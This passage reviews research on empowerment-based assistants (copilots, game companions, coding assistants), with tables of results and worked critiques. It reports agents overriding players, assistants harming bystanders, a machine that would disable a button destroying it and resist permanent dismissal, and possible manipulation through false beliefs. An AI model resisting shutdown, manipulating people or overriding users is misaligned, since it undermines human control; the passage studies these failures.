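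This setting favours empowerment because the person begins boxed in and any way out is progress. An idle assistant would almost always fail. A random one might still do well, since a trial counted as a failure only after 1,000 steps and random pushing would eventually leave a gap. Du and colleagues didn't include a random assistant in this experiment.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later made that comparison in versions of the same task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. It tested the proxy from the table that needs less computation, the variance of the person's final positions in random simulations. An assistant using this proxy worked well with two blocks but did worse than one acting at random when there were more.

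Variance is a crude substitute because it measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose a person in one state is equally likely to end up 10 cells to the left or 10 cells to the right. The variance is 100, but two equally likely outcomes give only 1 bit. In another state, the person is equally likely to end up in any of five adjacent cells, which gives 2.32 bits but a variance of only 2. An assistant that maximised variance would choose the first state, even though it offers fewer options.

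### An assistant that learns how much its partner matters

The 2024 paper's own assistant learns to make the person's actions count. It trains two estimates of how likely a later state is, one that uses the person's current action and one that ignores it. Its reward is the logarithm of their ratio:

reward = log [ p(later state | current state, both actions) / p(later state | current state, assistant's action) ]

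If the person's action makes the later state four times as likely, the reward is 2 bits (log₂ 4). If the same thing would have happened whatever the person did, the reward is zero. The calculation doesn't use the goal. In the grid world with two blocks, this assistant did about as well as the variance method but learned more slowly. It clearly outperformed the variance method when there were five or more blocks.

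The second test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The person was again simulated, this time by a program trained to imitate human play. The scores are for the whole kitchen, and the assistant's training never included them:

| Kitchen | Assistant trained on influence | Assistant that infers the reward | Variance method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
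| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new assistant beat the random one by 21, 40 and 32 per cent. This is better evidence of help than anything available for CEM, because the score did not depend on the assistant's motive and the improvement appeared in all three kitchens. The random assistant was also harder to beat than one might expect. Neither of the other trained assistants clearly beat it in any kitchen, and both did much worse in the Cramped Room. A comparison with an idle assistant would have shown whether some of the assistants hindered the player.

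In the Coordination Ring, the new assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced a dish sooner, but a human player might well prefer a companion that follows their lead.

One of the paper's further experiments may help explain the missing support in the thesis, though this is a guess. The assistant did far worse when it chose whatever gave the person the most influence immediately than when it also valued influence at later steps. CEM has a similar limit, since it doesn't plan a series of moves that makes the player worse off first and better off later. A companion would therefore often stay where it is when it has to leave the player's side to fetch something useful.

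The learned assistant would have to practise with its partner by trial and error before it was useful as a game character, and it would need to observe the partner's actions.

### Agents that learn to respond to each other

Transfer empowerment has had more success as an addition to a task reward than as part of a complete motive. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, worked on a problem with agents that train together. Such agents can come to rely on their partners' habits and stop reacting to what the partners actually do. The researchers therefore rewarded each agent for the shared task and for empowerment. Their version of transfer empowerment runs from one agent's action to the other's next action:

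transfer = max over p(a) of I(A of the speaker; next A of the listener)

This gives a listener a reason to let its behaviour depend on the speaker's signals. The dungeon companion's transfer term rewarded it for having influence over the player, whereas this one rewards an agent for being open to influence. Salge and Polani wanted a similar change for robots.

In the first task, a speaker that can't move sends symbols to guide a listener to a target. With three landmarks and three symbols, the added reward for transfer empowerment made no real difference. The listener reached the target in 91.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 92.0 per cent for MADDPG, a standard method that gives the learning process access to all the agents' observations. The researchers then used six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles that the listener couldn't see. With transfer empowerment, the listener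 reached the target in 61.1 per cent of episodes instead of 40.5, and the rate of hitting obstacles fell from 49.4 to 31.1 per cent.

Computing transfer empowerment for every pair soon becomes expensive in a larger group, so the other two tasks also used "joint" empowerment, the influence of all the agents' actions together on the next state. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without being told who should go where:

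| Training reward | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Task only (MADDPG) | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Task and actual influence on each other's actions | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Task and transfer empowerment | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Task and joint empowerment | 95.9% | 13.3% |

The method in the second row is a useful comparison because it rewards agents for actual rather than potential influence. To earn that reward, agents have to keep varying their actions even after they have found a good routine. Empowerment measures only potential influence, so it doesn't require this variation. In a driving simulator with three cars, joint empowerment also reduced collisions, from 12.7 to 5.6 per cent on roads with junctions and from 31.9 to 12.4 per cent on roads with obstacles.

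The researchers rewarded these agents for the same tasks they used to judge them. The experiments show that empowerment can improve the training of a team that already has a goal, but not that it can replace the goal. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledged that empowerment doesn't measure whether a reaction is good, and relied on the task reward for that. The agents played with the partners they had trained with, and the researchers left cooperation with unfamiliar partners, such as people, to future work.

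### Tests with people

No released game appears to have used a CEM companion, and no published study appears to have tested one with human players. The documented examples are research prototypes. According to CORDIS, the researchers built the companion's dungeon crawler to test the concept, and the thesis used its author's own game. The closest evidence comes from people who played or worked with other empowerment-based assistants.

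Du and colleagues believed that theirs was the first method to use empowerment successfully with real users. They tested it on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game is hard because the craft drifts, tips over and reacts faster than most people can. A "copilot" program replaces any of the player's commands that it estimates to be much worse than the best available action. It has no information about where the flags are, but it stores the player's last 20 commands.

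The researchers trained two copilots, both with a reward for landing in the right place. One also received a bonus for states that leave the craft controllable. To compute it, the program simulated ten random continuations, took the variance of the final positions and multiplied it by 0.001. Before involving people, Du and colleagues tried the copilots with simulated pilots that had different faults. The table gives the percentage of successful landings:

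| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The column without a copilot shows that the ordinary copilot harmed the pilot that made random errors, which landed less often with it than alone. Comparing only the two copilots would not have revealed this.

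Twenty people then played 25 practice games each, followed by 50 games with each copilot, in balanced order and without knowing how the copilots differed. The copilots had already trained with a simulated pilot and continued to learn as the person played. According to *AvE*, people landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher with it too (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Participants commented that the copilot steadied the craft but interfered somewhat with their sideways steering.

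The human part of the study had no games without a copilot, so it doesn't show how much either copilot helped. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), which tested a different kind of copilot, offers a rough comparison. Its eight participants landed at the goal 14 per cent of the time when they played *Lunar Lander* unaided. They used two joysticks and a different set-up, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but going by that rate, the copilot without the bonus may have been little better than none, in which case the bonus accounted for most of the help.

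The empowerment bonus did not replace the goal, however. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because the craft is easy to control while hovering but can't move once it has landed. The reward for landing limited this tendency, and CEM has no equivalent. The copilot also shares one craft with the player, so anything that steadies the craft gives the player more control. A companion with its own body has to help in some other way, and it can block the player in the meantime.

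The closest later test with people is outside games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a coding assistant trained to complete a program only as far as the next words were predictable, and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. Predictability was a rough stand-in for empowerment, on the reasoning that typing something obvious gives a person little influence over what follows. Eighteen people worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. The baseline was the same language model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. They accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the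 baseline's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.56 per suggestion against 12.91). It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with the baseline's 333. Whether the training helps programmers solve more problems was tested only in simulations, in which another language model played the programmer. With a small Llama model as the assistant and a Gemma model as the programmer, the pair solved 17.6 per cent of problems after the empowerment training and 6.4 per cent without it.

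## When more options do not help the player

In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed combining the three kinds of empowerment as a general motive for robots that live or work among people. They offered it in place of the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders and protect themselves.

In their proposal, the person's empowerment replaces the law against harm, because an injury, a locked door or a robot in the way all reduce what the person can do. Transfer empowerment, measured from the person to the robot, replaces the law of obedience. It rises when the robot responds consistently to the person's actions, which lets the person learn to direct it with gestures. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to preserve itself.

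Laws written in words would require the robot to understand "harm", whose meaning lawyers still dispute. Empowerment requires a forward model, a way to recognise people, and an account of what they can do and perceive, but no list of what they want. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocked a person's way but couldn't damage the robot, which had been given no rule about lasers. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, though this advantage became pronounced only when the person was close enough to walk past.

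Salge and Polani thought the method was best suited to preventing obstruction and harm with immediate consequences, and didn't claim to have a complete account of ethical behaviour. Laws often restrict people's freedom now to prevent damage later, and a calculation that covers only a few steps would include the restriction but not the damage prevented. But even in the short term, the proposal assumes that more options make a person better off, which is false in some fairly ordinary game situations.

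### Sixteen colours or three doors

Suppose a companion that maximises the player's empowerment can either give the player a paint set with 16 colours or open three doors to rooms the player wants to explore. The player will then choose one colour or one room, and the player's sensor covers both colour and position. The paint gives the player log2 16, or 4 bits, of empowerment, and the doors give log2 3, or 1.58 bits. If nothing else differs, the companion chooses to give the paint.

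A longer lookahead doesn't reliably solve this. If each room contains ten things the player could do, the doors lead to 30 outcomes, or 4.91 bits, and the companion opens them. But if the player also has time to paint a second piece of armour, there are 256 colour combinations, or 8 bits, so the companion chooses the paint again.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, gives a general version of this problem. A person has one of N possible goals, a robot doesn't know which, and both act for a fixed number of steps. The central result is a chain of inequalities:

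B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

Here G is the person's goal, A is their sequence of actions, and ξ is the resulting sequence of states. E is empowerment, the most influence the person could have over the sequence of states, and I(A → ξ) is the influence their actual behaviour has. I(G; ξ), which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation, is how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching what happens. B is a lower limit on goal revelation, calculated from how reliably the person would attain each goal.

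The chain implies that people who reliably get what they pursue also reveal what they wanted, and must have had the influence to bring it about. But people can have influence without revealing what they want or reliably getting it.

To prove this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can make either a board of switches or a set of rooms available. The person wants to enter one particular room. With seven switches, four rooms and three steps, the results are:

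| What the robot makes available | Empowerment, whole path | Empowerment, end state only | Goal revelation | Person reaches the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9.00 bits | 6.00 bits | 0 bits | Never |
| Rooms | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.00 bits | Always |

The person can flip any of seven switches or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 paths. With the rooms, the person can enter one of four at any of the three steps, or stay out, which gives 13 paths. The end-state column applies the simpler measure usual in game research to the same example. The switches can end up in 64 combinations, with at most three flipped, while the person can end up in only five places.

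The person can't leave a room after entering it, which lowers the rooms' whole-path figure. But free movement between the rooms would raise that figure only to 6.97 bits and wouldn't change the end-state figure. With enough switches or steps, the useless board can outscore the rooms by any margin.

Many games let players rearrange furniture, change clothes or drop things on the floor, even though few put a board of useless switches next to blocked rooms. Even if progress usually brings empowerment, as argued earlier, a companion can also raise empowerment in ways unrelated to progress.

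Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated a more favourable setting, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes. Average empowerment was 0.59 bits, and the person's behaviour turned 0.50 of those bits into goal revelation. In 57.8 per cent of environments, the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation. The researchers compared this with a coin flip, which understates the result, because a random choice among 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. Disagreements between the two measures were usually small.

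Empowerment is therefore a fairly good guide when every reachable outcome matters to someone. However, the rank correlation between the two measures fell from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. Most games have far more actions and outcomes than that.

The simplest fix is to restrict the player's sensor. If it leaves out colour, the paint adds 0 bits of empowerment and the companion opens the doors.

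Restricting the sensor works well in a finished game whose designer knows that colour is decoration. But if a level generator later adds guards who ignore anyone dressed in red, the companion will assign no value to the paint that would get the player past them. The restriction gives up some of the adaptability that made empowerment attractive for changing games. It also can't separate useful differences from useless ones of the same kind. If the alternative to the three rooms were 16 empty alcoves, the designer couldn't remove the alcoves from the calculation without removing the rooms, because the sensor distinguishes both by the player's position.

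### The right moves on the wrong keys

A player with four movement keys can reach four neighbouring cells, so their one-step empowerment is 2 bits. If a curse rearranges the keys so that each one does what another used to do, the player can still reach the same four cells, and one-step empowerment is still 2 bits. But a player who doesn't know about the curse goes the wrong way every time.

The companion's forward model includes the curse, but its calculation does not account for the player's surprise, so the companion has no reason to lift the curse. If the curse also let the player jump to a fifth cell, empowerment would rise to 2.32 bits and the companion would have a reason to leave the curse in place.

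Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation has the same weakness. In their smallest example, a person wants to reach one of two doors, and a working interface takes them to the chosen door 90 per cent of the time. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two controls, the person never reaches the door they want, but goal revelation stays the same, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer that a person who arrived at the left door wanted the right one. B, which depends on success, falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

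A player would probably learn a fixed rearrangement of the keys after a few mistakes, so the harm may be brief. The harm lasts if the keys change every turn in a way the program can predict but the player can't. In a milder form of the same problem, a companion may lead the player to a room full of unfamiliar levers and count them all as options.

One remedy, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues attribute to Reddy, Levine and Dragan, also rewards an interface when the person's commands depend consistently on the situation, on the assumption that people give more erratic commands when the controls make no sense to them. A companion could use this method only after watching the player for a while, and the method would fail with a player who kept confidently pressing the wrong keys.

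### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, change what the calculation counts. They start with a family of goals that people might have, each defined as a set of states. For each goal g, they calculate how capable the person is of attaining it from the current state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = γ · (the average of C over the possible next states) otherwise

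The average assumes that the person is pursuing g. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so success counts for less the longer it takes, and C is zero if the game ends without it. The person's power is then:

power(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable success, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With that value, four goals that each succeed half the time count as much as one certain goal. If a person is sure to attain whichever of k goals they choose, their power is log2 k, the same as empowerment for k outcomes.

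This deals with the paint if the family contains one goal for each room. All 16 colours leave the player in the same room, so the paint adds nothing. Opening the doors makes three more goals attainable. It also deals with the curse, because the calculation uses a model of how people behave. If the modelled player keeps pressing the usual keys, C is zero for every goal that those keys no longer reach.

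The model can include ordinary mistakes too. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who is more likely to pick the intended option than any other, but sometimes picks a wrong one, and does so more often from a long menu. The next table applies their formula with ζ = 2 to two such players, assuming that every option is a goal:

| Options | Careless player picks the intended one | Careless player's power | Careful player picks the intended one | Careful player's power |
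|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 0.89 bits | 96% | 1.48 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 92% | 2.33 bits |
| 16 | 33% | 0.80 bits | 78% | 3.30 bits |

For the careless player, about six options is best, and three doors are better than 16 colours even if every colour is a possible goal. The 16 colours give an empowerment of 4 bits regardless of who is playing.

This approach requires someone to supply both the family of goals and the model of the player. The program doesn't need to be told what this particular player wants, but it does need a description of what players might want and how they would go about getting it. A designer can easily list the quests in a finished role-playing game, but in a game that generates its own rules, a list written in advance may miss the most interesting new possibilities. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive goals from what language models have learned about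 people in general, which might help with this.

How the designer divides up the goals also affects the result. If the list has a separate goal for every colour, the paint again scores higher for a careful player. Heitzig and Potham recognise this kind of distortion and suggest that one way to avoid it is to treat every possible state as a goal. That removes the designer's judgement, but it turns the 16 colours back into 16 goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising this measure could game the choice of its goal family. So far the case for the measure rests on proofs and small worked examples, and Heitzig and Potham left tests with people to later work.

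### Two players and one companion

Even a perfect measure of one player's options leaves out everyone else's. Salge and Polani observed that control over something shared is limited, so if one agent has full control of it, the others have none. In a cooperative game, a companion that serves one player might therefore make things worse for another, even though the two aren't competing.

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested this in small grid worlds with an assistant, a simulated user whom it served and a simulated bystander. The user and the bystander could each reach their goal without making the other worse off. The researchers trained assistants on a sampled estimate of the user's empowerment and on three stand-ins that were easier to compute, such as the number of states the user could reach. In one example, all four kinds of assistant blocked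 a hallway with a box, which helped the user and shut the bystander out.

Their 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, replaces the hand-picked examples with 400 randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid. Each layout starts with boxes hemming in the user. The program estimated how much a person's next action would affect their position three steps later. It counted the bystander as disempowered if this influence, totalled over the whole playthrough, was lower with the trained assistant than with one acting at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts in each row:

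| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did harm in several ways. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

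An assistant that inferred the user's goal harmed the bystander at least as much as one that maximised empowerment, and much more once it could act from a distance. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant using it had less to gain from freezing the bystander. The damage seems to come from serving one person in a shared space, whichever method the assistant uses.

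The exact rates are harder to interpret because the comparison is with a random assistant. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander in the corner by accident, so an assistant that left the box alone could count as harmful. In the last row, a random assistant would also sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard the trained assistant had to meet. This may partly explain why the empowerment figure is lowest there. An idle assistant would have been a useful second comparison.

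Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested this objective in a separate set of 110 layouts, in 106 of which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached their goal more often, but the user reached theirs significantly less often. A companion with this objective would help its own player less, and it would need information about what every other person present can do.

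A plain sum can also favour a very unequal result. Suppose a companion can leave two players with 5 bits and 0 bits, or with 2 bits each. The sums are 5 and 4, so it chooses the first. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have least:

group power = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ · power of each person)

With ξ = 1, the unequal result scores −0.04 and the equal one scores 1.00. At this setting, no gain to one other person who also started with 1 bit can justify taking away someone's last bit of power. At ξ = 2, no gains to three such people can justify it. The formula protects a bystander well, but the designer has to decide how strongly, since calculating empowerment does not determine this.

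It may also have side effects. Heitzig and Potham expect that a machine might give people false beliefs about each other if this made them more successful, for instance by convincing each of two distrustful players that the other will cooperate. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, lists such manipulation among several possible problems and calls for independent attempts to make the method fail.

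### Winning, committing and playing alone

Some goals, such as winning the dungeon game, require a player to give up options permanently. Salge and Polani noted that an empowerment maximiser might like to stand at the edge of a cliff because it could jump, but would not jump if climbing back up were hard. A companion can similarly value its player having an open exit, but not using it.

Suppose the player stands on open floor next to the exit, and the companion can leave the gate open or shut it. With the gate open, the player can reach five cells, including the exit, for 2.32 bits. With it shut, there are four, for 2 bits. While the game continues, the companion's own empowerment is 2.32 bits and transfer empowerment is 1.58 bits. The companion assumes that the player acts at random, so an open gate brings a one-in-five chance that the game ends and both of these drop to zero. With the 2016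 weights, the scores are:

open: 0.5 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 1.86 + 0.3 × 1.27 = 1.91

shut: 0.5 × 2.00 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.3 × 1.58 = 1.94

The companion shuts the gate. The trust rule would change this, because it excludes winning just as it excludes a fatal shot. The open gate would then score 2.10 and the companion would open it, but only because its calculation would assume that the player won't walk through.

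Looking further ahead could make the problem worse. A companion that added up the player's empowerment over many future steps would gain from every extra step spent in the level and gain nothing after the level ended. At least for games that end, this counts against Salge and Polani's conjecture that considering the person's empowerment far enough ahead would produce all the right behaviour. A program could continue the calculation into the next level, but it would have to generate that level first, and this would not help in the last level.

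Heitzig and Potham's measure includes the player's ability to finish. It also accounts for the machine's future behaviour, so if a companion always shut the gate, the player's chance of finishing would be counted as zero. But finishing is only one of the goals in the measure. If the player can reliably attain a hundred goals, losing one lowers the measure by about 0.01 bits, and a companion might accept that loss to keep the other 99 available for longer.

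Heitzig and Potham's measure handles irreversible orders better than empowerment does. In one example, a person wants a machine to do one of two things that can't be undone, and gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, obeying immediately gives the person a capability of 0.89 for each goal. Asking once for confirmation raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay and extra chances for error. The machine therefore asks once and then obeys. A game companion could do the same before blowing up the only bridge. Heitzig and Potham argue that an empowerment maximiser would have no reason to ask, because its calculation doesn't allow for human mistakes.

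Players also give up options because they want a challenge, such as when they enter an arena whose door locks behind them or fight a boss alone after sending their companion away. A rule that maximises the player's empowerment treats both as losses, although most participants in the runner study preferred the levels that gave them less empowerment. Counting goals doesn't fully solve this. Heitzig and Potham found that their machine would usually let a person pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because the person would permanently lose its help. A companion built this way might agree to wait outside the arena but resist being dismissed for good, so a designer would probably have to put dismissal outside its control.

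The remaining reply is to work out what the player is trying to do. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as the person acts. The faster the weights changed, the more the machine would behave like an ordinary assistant rather than one that preserves options in general. If a companion became 90 per cent sure that the player wanted to leave, shutting the gate would remove most of the weighted total, so the companion would keep it open to serve that goal.

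This requires a list of goals and a model of how players pursue each one, and the original rule was meant to work without either. The player's behaviour may also reveal little about their goal. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, identifying one of five goals took 2.32 bits of information, and a single step revealed 0.50 bits on average. Most of the rest was lost because outcomes were random, and a little because different goals led to the same action. A wrong guess can also harm the player. In earlier tests, assistants that inferred goals sometimes pushed a block onto the person's actual destination.

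Many role-playing games already ask players to select an active quest. A companion could use that selection instead of guessing the player's goal or ignoring it, but this would only work in games where someone has written quests.
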